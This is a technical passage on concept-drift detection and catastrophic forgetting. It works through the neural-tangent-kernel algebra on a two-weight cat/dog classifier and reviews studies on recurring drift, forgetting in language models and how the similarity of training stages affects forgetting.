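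One family of detectors compares recent inputs with earlier ones without using labels, so it cannot detect the hyena ruling. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic computed from them alone, whatever happens to the labels. In its tests, changing only the rule moved none of the warning measures. When the inputs change along with the rule, these detectors do raise an alarm, as *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes, but they are responding to the change in inputs.

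Tracking the model's mistakes can reveal a change of rule, but mistakes also rise when unfamiliar inputs arrive. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) cites a 2023 proof by Hinder and colleagues that no detector based on a model's loss alone can catch every real drift. Ashrafee and colleagues first used a detector that measures a separate pretrained network's uncertainty about each picture. It caught only about half of the natural changes between the older and newer photographs, while a detector that compared the network's internal features caught nearly all of them.

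Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, proposes a way to name the kind of drift. Two classifiers try to guess whether an example comes from an old stretch of data or a recent one. One gets only the input, and the other gets the input and its label. With Z for the stretch (old or recent), information theory splits the total difference into two parts:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The first term on the right measures how much information the input gives about the stretch, and the second measures how much the label adds. After the hyena ruling, the pictures give no information about the stretch, so the first term is zero. The second is positive because a hyena labeled "cat" must be recent. If the share of black animals rises while some white ones still appear, the first term is positive and the second is zero.

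The two terms together cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, which is all the information needed to tell two equally common stretches apart. If black animals completely replace white ones, the pictures alone identify the stretch, so the first term equals ln 2 and the second is zero whether or not the labelling rule has changed. In this case, the standing example of forgetting, the data cannot show whether the old knowledge is still correct. Oda's monitor reports such cases as "incomparable" and recommends collecting more data, which here would mean labelling some white animals.

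Oda tested the monitor on four kinds of artificial stream, ten runs each. It raised no false alarms, missed no drifts and identified the kind correctly every time, after a delay of 500 to 1,650 examples. An input-based detector missed every change of rule. Knowing the kind of drift also saved labels. After one change of rule, retraining raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862, but after a change in the inputs alone, it used 2,000 labels to gain 0.002. The model already handled the new inputs well there. Virtual drift can still require retraining when the model does not, as with a classifier trained only on white animals. The monitor also depends on prompt labels. When labels arrived 1,000 examples late, it detected real drift 1,000 examples later.

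### When old conditions return

Under recurring drift, knowledge that is wrong now can become correct again later. A model with one set of weights that keeps adapting loses each old pattern while that pattern is absent from the data, which is why *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) keeps separate forecasting models for separate patterns.

How much this loss matters depends on how quickly the model can relearn. *Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model for tabular data whose weights never change. The model predicts from a set of recent labelled rows, so it forgets a pattern when the rows showing it drop out of the set. In the first five batches after an old pattern returned, its accuracy was between 0.17 and 0.51 because it was still applying the rule that held just before. With rows stored from the pattern's earlier appearance, accuracy was at least 0.99. Emptying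 the set when a change occurred and starting again gave 0.81 to 0.88.

The benefit of storing old rows is the area between two accuracy curves. If a pattern lasts for J batches, the average gain over relearning is approximately

gain = (1/J) · Σ max(0, a_stored − a_j), for j = 1 to J − 1

where a_stored is the accuracy with the stored rows and a_j is the accuracy after relearning from j batches. Suppose a_stored is 0.95 and relearning gives 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and then 0.95. If the pattern lasts five batches, the gain is (0.35 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0)/5 = 0.12. If it lasts fifty, the gain is only 0.012. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the model learned some patterns from 50 rows and needed more than 1,000 for others, so a memory is worth much more for some patterns than for others.

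Stored data help only if the learner matches them to the right pattern. Wu and colleagues shifted the true boundaries between patterns by 200 rows, so that the stored segments of 500 rows mixed two patterns. Before the shift, using the stored data beat starting again by 3.1 percentage points. After it, using them was 3.7 points worse.

Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, analysed the same trade-off mathematically. Their learner tracks a number that jumps S times among M recurring values over T noisy observations. Its total error grows like √(S·T) if it starts afresh after every jump, and like √(M·T) if it pools all observations of the same value. With 100 jumps among 4 values, pooling cuts the error by a factor of about 5. But a learner that notices jumps late or misses short ones assigns some observations to the wrong value, and reusing them adds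 a bias that can build up. Gafni and colleagues therefore limit how much any old block of data can influence later estimates, and find that an intermediate amount of reuse works best. Their method reaches the √(M·T) rate if the number of jumps is at most roughly √T, and they prove that no method can reach it when there are many more jumps.

### Forgetting on purpose

These results make a case for letting a model forget some things deliberately. Cossu and colleagues describe forgetting as a way to manage limited resources, provided that the model discards knowledge according to its relevance. They also note that this is hard in a deep network, where the same internal features serve many kinds of input, so removing one outdated rule can disturb others. Forgetting may also be part of ordinary learning. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that in a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns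 from rewards, forgetting rose and fell with the agent's prediction error as it took in new information.

Recurring drift is a reason to make deliberate forgetting reversible. *Towards Reversible Forgetting* (2026) considers AI agents that work inside companies, where a redesigned system or a replaced rule makes old knowledge misleading. It proposes sorting knowledge into what should influence the agent now, what should lie dormant and what the company should retire. These are design hypotheses that have not been tested in experiments. Making knowledge dormant is not enough when a company has to erase data, because the company could still recover it.

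## How training on new data changes answers on old data

Forgetting builds up one gradient step at a time, and a few lines of algebra give the effect of a single step. Take a network with one output, f(x), whose correct value is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Let its loss on an example b be half the squared error, ½(f(b) − y)², where y is the correct value. (Squared error keeps the algebra shorter than the logarithmic loss does.) The gradient of this loss is the error, e(b) = f(b) − y, multiplied by ∇f(b), the list of slopes of the output on b with respect to each weight. A step with learning rate η therefore moves the weights by

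Δw = −η · e(b) · ∇f(b)

Any other example, a, has its own list of slopes, ∇f(a). If the step is small, the output on a changes by about the sum, over all the weights, of a's slope times the distance that the weight moved:

Δf(a) ≈ ∇f(a) · Δw = −η · e(b) · K(a, b), with K(a, b) = ∇f(a) · ∇f(b)

This change is the interference of b with a. In 2018, Jacot and colleagues named K, the inner product of the two lists of slopes, the neural tangent kernel. K is positive when the same weight changes raise both outputs and negative when changes that raise one output lower the other. It is zero when the outputs depend on separate weights or when the effects of shared weights cancel.

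Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, use this formula to derive two conditions for a network to learn without forgetting. K(b, b) must not be zero, or a step on b could not correct the error on b. K(a, b) must be zero for every other example a. A lookup table meets both conditions but cannot generalise, so they relax the second and require only that K(a, b) be close to zero whenever a and b are dissimilar. Ordinary networks often fail to meet even this weaker condition, and so does a classifier with only two weights.

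### Four animals and two weights

Suppose the cat-or-dog classifier receives two numbers for each picture. Feature 1 is contrast with the background, which is positive if the animal stands out more than average and negative if it blends in. Feature 2 is ear shape, which is positive for pointed ears, negative for floppy ones and zero if the picture doesn't show the ears. The score is w₁ × contrast + w₂ × ears, and a positive score means "cat".

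In these pictures, cats lie on dark sofas and dogs stand in snow. White cats stand out and white dogs blend in, so contrast alone is enough to tell white cats from white dogs. For black animals the cue is reversed, because black cats blend in and black dogs stand out. Only the pictures of black animals happen to show the ears.

| Animal | Contrast | Ears | Correct value | Score after white stage | Score after black stage |
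|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cat | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | −0.44 |
| White dog | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.44 |
| Black cat | −0.8 | 0.6 | +1 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Black dog | 0.8 | −0.6 | −1 | 0.8 | −1 |

*Continual Feature Selection* (Lesort, 2022) uses the term "local spurious feature" for a cue, like contrast, that correlates with the labels within a stage but not across the whole stream. Lesort's example is a set of pictures in which every car is red and every bike is white.

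Training starts from weights of (0, 0). In a linear score, the slope with respect to each weight is the value of its feature, so K between two animals is the inner product of their features. The ear feature is zero in every white picture, so the ear weight stays at 0 and the white stage ends with weights of (1, 0). With these weights, the black cat scores −0.8, which is a failure to generalise.

When the black stage begins, the black cat's error is −0.8 − 1 = −1.8, and K(white cat, black cat) is 1 × (−0.8) + 0 × 0.6 = −0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the black cat raises the black cat's score by 0.18 and changes the white cat's score by −0.1 × (−1.8) × (−0.8) = −0.144, from 1 to 0.856. The black dog is the mirror image of the black cat, so a step on the black dog, or on a batch averaged over both, has the same effect.

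Every later step points in the same direction, so the weights travel along a straight line:

(1, 0) + a · (−0.8, 0.6)

When the weights have moved a distance a along the line, the black cat scores a − 0.8 and the white cat scores 1 − 0.8a. Training stops when the black cat's score reaches 1, at a = 1.8, where the weights are (−0.44, 1.08). The white cat now scores −0.44 and the white dog 0.44, so the classifier gets every white animal wrong.

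Weights of (1, 3) would have given all four animals exactly the right values. Training also passed through weights that gave all four scores the right sign, where a was between 0.8 and 1.25, but it didn't stop there. By a = 1.25 the classifier already labelled both black animals correctly, with scores of 0.45 and −0.45. The rest of the stage only pushed those scores out to 1 and −1, and this made the classifier mislabel every white animal.

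Lesort argues that when a model relies on a local spurious feature, its loss on old data may have to rise temporarily before it reaches a more general solution, so a method that forbids any rise could be harmful. That can happen, but the loss doesn't have to rise in the example with four animals. Raising the ear weight from 0 to 3 and leaving the contrast weight alone would move the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 3) without changing the score of either white animal.

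### Why the damage starts slowly and then continues

At the end of the white stage the error on the white cat is zero, so the white loss is at its minimum, where it is flat. To first order, a step on b changes the loss on a by e(a) · Δf(a) = −η · e(a) · e(b) · K(a, b), and this is zero when e(a) is zero. What remains is the second-order part, ½Δf(a)², which grows with the square of the distance. For the white cat it is

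½ · (0.8a)² = 0.32a²

The first step, to a = 0.18, adds only 0.010 to the white loss, while the black loss falls from 1.62 to 1.31. At twice that distance, the white loss is four times as large, about 0.041. By the end of the stage, the white loss is 1.04.

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues derive the corresponding equation for continuous training in two stages in *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025). With squared error, the old loss rises at a rate equal to the sum of −e(a) · e(b) · K(a, b) over all pairs of old and new examples, for any inputs and any amount of change in the network's features. For the two cats the rate is 0.64 · a · (1.8 − a). It is zero at the start, when there is no error on white animals, and at the end, when there is no error left on black ones. Forgetting is fastest halfway, at a = 0.9. With the logarithmic loss the old error is never exactly zero, so the old loss has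 a slope from the beginning, but this slope is small for a well-learned example.

Suppose each batch contained both a white cat and a black cat, as with shuffled data. Along the same line, the white cat's gradient would push the weights back with strength 0.64a, which grows with the damage, while the black cat's would push them forward with strength 1.8 − a. The two would balance at a ≈ 1.10, where all four answers are right. The rest of the gradient would move the weights off the line, toward (1, 3).

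Without white animals there is no such push, and nothing brings the weights back after the stage. The loss on black animals is zero for every pair of weights with −0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 1, including (1, 3). Training stops at (−0.44, 1.08) because that is the first such pair it reaches, and the gradient is zero when the error is zero.

### What happens when the stages repeat

If the developers return to white animals and then to black ones, and train until the error vanishes each time, the classifier recovers. After n rounds, each made of a white stage and then a black stage, the white cat scores

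1 − 1.44 × 0.64^(n − 1)

The scores are −0.44, 0.08, 0.41 and 0.62 after the first four rounds, and 0.90 after the seventh. From the second round on, the classifier labels every animal correctly at the end of each round, and its weights approach (1, 3).

The factor 0.64 is the squared cosine of the angle between the two cats' feature lists, so this angle determines how fast the model recovers. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, prove the general result for linear models with more weights than the data of any one stage can determine. Training such a model on a stage to convergence moves its weights to the nearest ones that fit that stage. If some set of weights fits all the stages, which requires any drift to be virtual, no stage moves the model farther from that set.

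In the animal example, the distance from the weights to (1, 3) is 3.16 at the start, 3 after the white stage and 2.4 after the black stage. The weights therefore get closer to a complete solution during the black stage, even though the classifier ends that stage misclassifying every white animal.

Evron and colleagues also prove that forgetting in a linear model depends heavily on whether training stages repeat. If each stage comes only once, some sequences make the model forget almost everything. If the same stages return in a cycle or in random order, forgetting shrinks toward zero. With two alternating stages, worst-case forgetting falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of stages completed. These results apply to plain training, without stored examples or any other measure against forgetting.

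### Networks whose features change

In the animal classifier, K stays the same throughout because the two features are fixed. A deep network computes its own features, and training on new data changes them, so K changes too.

Lan and colleagues work out K for a network with one hidden layer. Let hᵢ be the activation of hidden unit i, hᵢ′ the slope of its activation function, and uᵢ the readout weight attached to it. Then

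K(a, b) = Σ hᵢ(a) hᵢ(b) + (a · b + 1) · Σ uᵢ² hᵢ′(a) hᵢ′(b)

The first sum comes from the readout weights and is zero if the two inputs activate different hidden units. The second part comes from the weights below the readout and can be nonzero even then, so separate representations don't always prevent interference. For example, suppose a hidden unit with the S-shaped tanh function receives a signal of 0 for a and 1 for b. Its activations are 0 and 0.76, which multiply to zero, but its slopes are 1 and 0.42, which multiply to 0.42. A step on b then changes the answer on a by moving the weights that feed the hidden unit.

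Graldi and colleagues tested how much changing features add to forgetting. A setting in their networks, γ₀, controls how far the features move during training. Near 0 they hardly move (lazy training), and at 1 they change a great deal. On CIFAR-10 split into stages, forgetting was low and almost constant for small γ₀, then rose sharply above a threshold. The final average error was lowest at γ₀ ≈ 0.1, for narrow and wide networks alike. When the networks trained on all ten classes together, more feature learning lowered the error over the whole range. Feature learning, which helps with shuffled data, is therefore partly responsible for forgetting when the data come in stages.

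These experiments may also settle a disagreement among earlier studies, some of which found that wider networks forget less while others found no such benefit. In Graldi and colleagues' experiments, width reduced forgetting below the threshold and made no difference above it. They think the networks in the studies that found a benefit were unintentionally trained in the lazy regime. The networks in their own experiments were small by current standards. Their exact calculations for infinitely wide networks showed the same pattern, but used only 30 pictures of digits.

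### Forecasting the loss before training

If the kernel K stays constant, one can calculate the network's answers at the end of the new stage without simulating each training step. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020) wrote the forgetting of an old stage as a sum over later stages. Each term multiplies the overlap between the old stage and a later one by the residual, which is the error on the later stage's data when that stage begins. If the network already answers the new data correctly, the residual is zero, so training on that data doesn't change the network. A later stage can also cancel the damage from an earlier one.

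Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, use a closely related expression to forecast the change in every old answer. Let r_B be the list of errors on the new data before training, K_AB the table of K values between old and new examples, and K_BB the table among the new examples. After training to convergence with squared error, the outputs on the old inputs have changed by

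Δf_A = −K_AB · (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ · r_B

Here λ is the strength of an optional penalty on moving the weights, and I is the identity matrix. Calculating the right-hand side requires the new examples and some old inputs, but no old labels or training. For the two cats, with λ = 0, K_AB is −0.8, K_BB is 1 and r_B is −1.8. The forecast is −1.44, which equals the white cat's fall from 1 to −0.44.

Hidekel and Raviv compared forecast changes with real ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In their main experiments, they froze each large pretrained image network and trained only a readout on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, in 10 or 20 stages. The similarity was 0.994 for one network and above 0.9999 for two others. It was also above 0.99 for small networks on split digits and split CIFAR-10.

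The near-perfect matches are weaker evidence than they look, because with a frozen backbone, a linear readout and squared error, the formula solves the training problem exactly. A match therefore mainly confirms that the algebra is right and that training converged. Hidekel and Raviv attribute the slightly lower figure of 0.994 to incomplete convergence. The small networks are a better test, although the formula works well on them partly because they stay close to the lazy regime. Cosine similarity also compares only the directions of the two lists, so a forecast with the right pattern but the wrong size would still score 1.

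### Forgetting concentrates in a few directions

The theory also describes how the old scores change together. With 50 old pictures and 10 possible labels there are 500 scores, and later training could in principle change them in any combination. Hidekel and Raviv split the actual changes into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of the table of K values among the old pictures. Forgetting was low-rank in the sense that between one and six patterns accounted for 50–90% of it, measured as squared change in the scores. In a closer analysis of split digits, one pattern accounted for 78% and six for 97%.

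Forgetting might look concentrated in a few patterns only because a few patterns dominate the table of K values in most networks. To check, Hidekel and Raviv kept the same tables but replaced the real errors on the new data with random errors of equal size. They measured concentration with the participation ratio, (Σe)²/Σe², where e is the squared change in each pattern. Like effective rank, this ratio is a rough count of the patterns that matter. It was 1.6 for the real forgetting and 123 for the random errors, compared with 16.5 for the strengths of the patterns in the table itself. The concentration therefore comes mostly from how the real errors on the new data line up with particular old patterns. Learning the new digits was nearly as concentrated, with a ratio of 2.2.

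The number of vulnerable patterns grows with the number of labels because each label has its own row of readout weights. With a frozen backbone, the table of K values therefore contains the same patterns once for every label. If the representation has k strong patterns, a classifier with C labels has about C × k vulnerable ones. Hidekel and Raviv found k between 1 and 5 for the features they tested, which gives 10 to 50 vulnerable patterns for ten labels. Penalizing changes in only the most vulnerable patterns cut forgetting on split digits from 99.6 to 11.3 percentage points, which further supports this account.

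The most limiting assumption is that the backbone is frozen. If a whole deep network trains, K changes during the stage, and the formula captures only part of the change in the answers. Even in the small networks, the vulnerable directions turned by an average of 26 degrees over four later stages of digits, and by 34 degrees on CIFAR-10. The overall size of K_AB predicted which earlier stages would degrade most well on the digits (rank correlation 0.88) but poorly on CIFAR-10 (0.36). Hidekel and Raviv give no forecast for long sequences of stages, and their analysis assumes squared error, whereas language models use a logarithmic loss.

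### How far the formula carries in language models

In early tests on language models, gradient inner products predicted forgetting poorly. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on 85 tasks. They recorded how much each copy's loss rose on about 140,000 documents of the kind used in its original training. The inner product of old and new gradients had a correlation of only 0.06 with this forgetting. Replacing the new gradient with the actual weight change gave a correlation of −0.003.

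Forgetting was far from random, though. Just three underlying patterns accounted for more than 69% of the variation in forgetting across tasks and documents. This low-rank structure differs from Hidekel and Raviv's because it describes which documents are forgotten across many tasks, while theirs describes how the scores of one old stage move together.

A narrower test supported the formula. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, sorted test questions by whether a model answered them correctly, then trained it on the ones it got wrong. For each question it had got right, they calculated S, the inner product of that question's loss gradient with the gradient of the new training data. The old loss should change by about −η · S, so it should rise when S is negative. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a model with 1.5 billion weights forgot 48.9% of the third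 of negative-S questions with the most negative values, and 1.4% of the third closest to zero. Forgetting was higher in the most negative third in all 20 combinations of five models and four tests, although in one case the rates were close, at 12.6% and 11.1%.

Both findings can be right. Yang and colleagues compared extremes among questions the model had just answered correctly, while Jin and Ren looked for a correlation across every document and task. A measure that identifies the worst cases may still be a weak predictor for ordinary ones.

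Yang and colleagues also split S into the contributions of individual weights. For the same model on MMLU, 47.7% of the weights contributed +692 in total and the rest −1,851, which sum to −1,159. Interference in a large model is the net of large positive and negative contributions, whereas in the animal classifier it all came through the contrast weight.

Errors in the small-step approximation also build up over a training run. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) studied fine-tuning with LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small add-on to them. For each fact the model should keep, they tracked the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one. They made small changes to the weights, measured how the margins changed, and used the results to predict the effect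 of other small changes. Across six models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998.

But five preregistered forecasts of forgetting that Su and Zhang based on these measurements failed. In the smallest model, losing a fact took a weight change about 18 times the size of the largest one they had checked the predictions on.

They then tried only to set an upper limit on the chance that a fact's margin falls almost to zero. A version that assumed the responses stay fixed during training failed in 14 of 112 conditions. The failures involved 34 facts, and the responses for each had changed by at least that fact's distance from the boundary. A version that allowed for the change held in all 112 conditions, but it can cover only facts whose responses change by less than that distance. As in Graldi and colleagues' networks, the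 simple account fails where training changes the sensitivities.

The formula is also for plain gradient descent, in which each step depends only on the current batch. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which bases each step on a running average of past gradients. Su and Zhang found that under Adam the responses stopped scaling with the size of the nudge after about ten steps, whereas under plain gradient descent they scaled with it throughout the run.

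*A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) traces part of the forgetting to this running average. In three families of language models, the current gradient protected the probability of old answers while the accumulated history lowered it, mostly through older gradients from the new task. The models usually became better at telling the old answers apart but gave less probability to that set of answers as a whole. Resetting the history lowered the final loss on the old task in longer runs. An Adam step can therefore damage old answers even when K for the current batch predicts that it will help them.

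## How the similarity of old and new data affects forgetting

Training on new data changes an old answer only if the kernel K links the two, but the most similar stages often don't interfere most. If black animals were almost identical to white ones, a classifier that classified the white ones correctly would already be nearly right about the black ones, and training on the black ones would hardly move its weights. Forgetting requires enough overlap for updates to affect the old answers and enough difference for the new data to cause updates. For linear models, one can calculate this trade-off exactly.

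### The angle between two stages

In the linear models of Evron and colleagues, as described earlier, training on a stage moves the weights to the nearest ones that fit it. Let w* be the smallest set of weights that fits every stage, and call w − w* the gap. Training on a stage then changes the gap by a projection, P:

gap after = P · gap before

The projection removes the part of the gap that affects the scores on that stage's inputs and leaves the rest as it was. If the weights start at zero and the model trains on two stages with inputs X₁ and X₂, the squared error averaged over both stages is

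F = ½ · ‖X₁P₂P₁w*‖²

The ½ comes from the averaging, since the error on the later stage is zero.

Suppose each stage contains a single input direction, x₁ for the old data and x₂ for the new, both of length 1 and at an angle t to each other. After the old stage, the gap has no part along x₁, so it lies at right angles to x₁. Its size, B, is the size of the part of the joint solution that the old stage leaves undetermined. The gap's component along x₂ is B sin t, and training on the new data removes it by moving the weights that distance along x₂. Such a move changes the score on x₁ by cos t times its length. The error on the old data is therefore

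B · cos t · sin t

and its square is (B²/4) · sin²(2t). It vanishes at 0 and 90 degrees and peaks at 45, where the error is B/2. The factor sin t reflects how much the new data still have to correct, and cos t reflects how much of the correction spills over onto the old data.

The formula reproduces the result for the four animals. The white stage ended at weights of (1, 0) and the joint solution was (1, 3), so B is 3. The white cat's features are (1, 0) and the black cat's are (−0.8, 0.6), so cos t = −0.8 and sin t = 0.6. The error is 3 × (−0.8) × 0.6 = −1.44, as before. The two cats are 143 degrees apart, but the black dog is the black cat's mirror image and is only 37 degrees from the white cat. For forgetting, the stages are therefore 37 degrees apart, which is close to the worst case of 45 degrees, where the error would be 1.5 with the same B.

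The peak at 45 degrees depends on holding B fixed while the angle varies. If we instead hold the labels fixed, so that both cats must score exactly 1, then B is tan(t/2) and the error simplifies to cos t · (1 − cos t).

| Angle between white and black cat | B | Error on white cat | White cat's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.27 | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| 60° | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
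| 120° | 1.73 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 143° | 3.00 | −1.44 | −0.44 |
| 170° | 11.43 | −1.96 | −0.96 |

Below 90 degrees, training on the black cat pushes the white cat's score a little above 1. This raises the squared error, so it counts as forgetting, but the classifier still answers "cat". Above 90 degrees, the white cat's score falls further below 1 as the angle increases, and from about 128 degrees the classifier labels the white cat a dog. At 180 degrees, the black cat would have exactly the white dog's features, so no weights could give both the right label. For this classifier, that amounts to real drift. Similar inputs therefore cause little forgetting if their labels agree and a great deal if their labels conflict. Evron and colleagues rule out the extreme cases by assuming that a joint solution exists and limiting its size.

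A realistic stage has many input directions. Two such stages can be compared by pairing up their directions, closest pair first, and measuring the angle between each pair, called a principal angle. Evron and colleagues prove that a linear model forgets nothing, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees.

This contradicts Doan and colleagues, who concluded from the same kind of model that the risk of forgetting is higher when stages are more similar. Their formula for two stages matches the one above, but they based this conclusion on an upper limit that uses only the smallest angle. Evron and colleagues give a counterexample in which the new stage contains the old stage's only input plus one more. The upper limit on forgetting is 0.25, but the true value is zero because the new data include the old data.

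### Small steps and repeated stages

Similarity between neighbouring stages does not protect the stages that came long before. Each new stage shrinks the gap by the cosine of the angle it turns through, so a small turn hardly shrinks it at all. If the input direction turns through 90 degrees in m equal steps, the error on the first stage ends up as

B · cosᵐ(90°/m)

A single jump of 90 degrees leaves no error. Two steps of 45 degrees leave 0.5B, ten steps of 9 degrees leave 0.88B, and a hundred steps leave 0.99B. With many small steps, the gap barely shrinks but rotates until it points along the oldest data. Evron and colleagues use a slow turn of this kind to build the sequences, mentioned earlier, that make a model forget almost everything. Gradual change helped networks stay plastic in the benchmarks described earlier, but it can cause more forgetting than abrupt change, at least in a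 linear model.

Repetition also changes which stages are worst. If two stages alternate and the model has completed k stages in all, the most it can forget is

½ · max over the angles θ of (cos²θ)ᵏ⁻¹ · sin²θ

Worst-case forgetting is largest when sin²θ = 1/k, which gives an angle of 45 degrees after one round (k = 2), about 18 degrees after five rounds and about 6 degrees after fifty. After one round, worst-case forgetting is 0.125 for stages 45 degrees apart and 0.015 for stages 10 degrees apart. After ten rounds, it is below 0.000001 at 45 degrees but still 0.008 at 10 degrees. Nearly aligned stages cause little forgetting each time, but they also bring the weights only slightly closer to the joint solution, so the forgetting lasts.

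With three or more different stages, Evron and colleagues prove limits that do not depend on the angles. Let T be the number of different stages, k the number completed, d the number of weights, and r the number of independent input directions in a stage. If the stages return in a fixed cycle, worst-case forgetting after at least T full cycles lies between

T² / (24e · k) and the smaller of T² / √k and T² · (d − r_max) / (2k)

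where r_max is the largest r of any stage. If a random draw picks each stage, expected forgetting is at most

9 · (d − r_avg) / k

where r_avg is the average r. The maximum possible forgetting is 1, so these limits can take a long time to become informative. For a cycle of five stages, T²/√k drops below 1 only after 625 stages, or 125 cycles. The random-order limit doesn't grow with the number of different stages. If d − r_avg is 10, it drops below 1 after 90 stages, however many kinds there are.

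The proofs assume that some set of weights of length at most 1 fits all the stages, and that no stage's data determines every weight. They also assume that the inputs are scaled so that multiplying a vector by any stage's data matrix never makes it longer, and that the model is trained to zero error at each stage. If no single set of weights fits all the stages, as under real drift, some error remains however many times the stages are repeated.

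### Similarity as the network represents it

Experiments on image networks had found that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity before the linear theory explained such a peak. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained three common types of image network on one classification problem and then on another. Their results looked contradictory at first, because similar data seemed to cause less forgetting in one experiment and more in another. A network that had learned to tell ships from trucks forgot less if it then trained on planes and cars than if it trained on cats and horses. But when a network first learned to classify deer, dogs, ships and trucks and then trained on planes and cars, it lost more performance on ships and trucks than on deer and dogs.

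In the version published in 2021, Ramasesh and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classes were animals and artifacts (man-made objects), ten of each kind at a time. The table shows how many percentage points performance fell on the first stage's classes.

| First stage | Later stage | Loss on animals | Loss on artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
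| Animals | Other animals | 8.9 | |
| Animals | Artifacts | 18.3 | |
| Artifacts | Other artifacts | | 28.8 |
| Artifacts | Animals | | 37.2 |
| Animals and artifacts | Other animals | 17.5 | 15.3 |
| Animals and artifacts | Other artifacts | 20.6 | 23.3 |

In the first four rows, a later stage of the same kind does clearly less harm than one of a different kind. In the last two rows it does more harm, but only by 2 to 3 points, which is about the size of the reported uncertainties.

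Ramasesh and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the network represents the pictures. A network trained only on vehicles hasn't learned to represent animals differently from vehicles, so it represents all later pictures much like the old ones. This puts it on the high-similarity side of the peak, where a little more difference means more forgetting. A network trained on both kinds represents them separately, which makes animals different enough from vehicles to fall on the other side of the peak, where more difference means less forgetting.

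To make this precise, they froze the features after the first stage and trained only the readout. The change in an old score then depends on the inner products between the old and new representations, which make up the readout part of K. They measured similarity by the size of these inner products, scaled so that identical sets of pictures have a similarity of 1.

They then tested the account in two ways. First, they added an "other" class of assorted pictures to the first stage so that the network would represent unfamiliar pictures differently. This lowered the measured similarity between the stages and reduced forgetting. Second, they blended each new picture and its label with an old picture and its label in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst when the blend was about 10–20% old and milder with purely new data, even though one would normally expect some old data to help.

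The frozen-feature model is a simplification. Ramasesh and colleagues chose it because the layers nearest the output changed most during the later stage, while the early layers changed little. Their networks also started from random weights. Dyer and Lewkowycz (2022), in *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, report that large pretrained networks resist forgetting far better, and that this resistance increases with the size of the model and its pretraining data. The losses in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much a current pretrained model would forget.

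### Similar features and similar readouts

Two problems can be alike in the features they need or in how the readout should combine those features. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) give examples of each in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*. Sorting digits into odd and even can use the same features as sorting them into small and large, but with a different readout. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could share a readout.

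To vary the two kinds of similarity separately, they trained a small "student" network to copy the outputs of one fixed "teacher" network and then those of another. The inputs were random numbers drawn from the same distribution throughout. The student used the same hidden layer for both teachers but a separate readout for each. Unlike in the linear theory, where the inputs change and a single rule fits them all, here the rule changes while the input distribution stays the same, and the student always uses the readout for the rule that applies.

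Each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, so the student had room to copy both. Lee and colleagues derived equations for the student's error at every point in training, in the limit of very high-dimensional inputs. Forgetting was worst when the teachers' features were partly similar. With identical features, the student forgot quickly after the switch and then recovered. With unrelated features, it forgot nothing for a while and only a little later. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can give unrelated teachers separate hidden units but has trouble doing so for related ones.

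Simulations with much wider networks, which varied both kinds of similarity, gave less clear-cut results that depended on when forgetting was measured. The peak temporary loss was lowest when the features were unrelated and the readouts identical, while the loss at the end of training was lowest when both were identical. Two almost identical teachers could cause a large temporary loss that later training corrected, so they would rank among the worst pairs in a test soon after the switch but not in one at the end. For most fixed values of one kind of similarity, though, forgetting still peaked at an intermediate value of the other.

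A student learned a second teacher faster at the start if it was related to the first, but it often got stuck at a higher error than a student whose second teacher was unrelated. A developer who chooses similar stages to speed up early progress may therefore end up with higher error later.

### When a change of style protects old classes

More recent work on image benchmarks has found that an added difference between stages can reduce forgetting. Chen and Zhou, in *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025), compared two versions of the same class-incremental benchmark. In the ordinary version, each stage introduced new classes of photographs from CIFAR-100. The other version used the same sequence of classes, but a style-transfer program had redrawn each stage's pictures in a style unique to that stage. The table gives forgetting and average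 accuracy, in percentage points, for six methods of reducing forgetting, each run on both versions.

| Method | Forgetting, one style | Forgetting, new style each stage | Accuracy, one style | Accuracy, new style each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 59.4 | 26.0 | 58.9 | 61.2 |
| BiC | 42.8 | 16.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| MEMO | 16.9 | 7.6 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| LwF | 49.4 | 23.5 | 50.5 | 48.0 |
| DER | 40.3 | 0.5 | 62.5 | 72.0 |
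| L2P | 4.4 | 13.5 | 91.4 | 61.4 |

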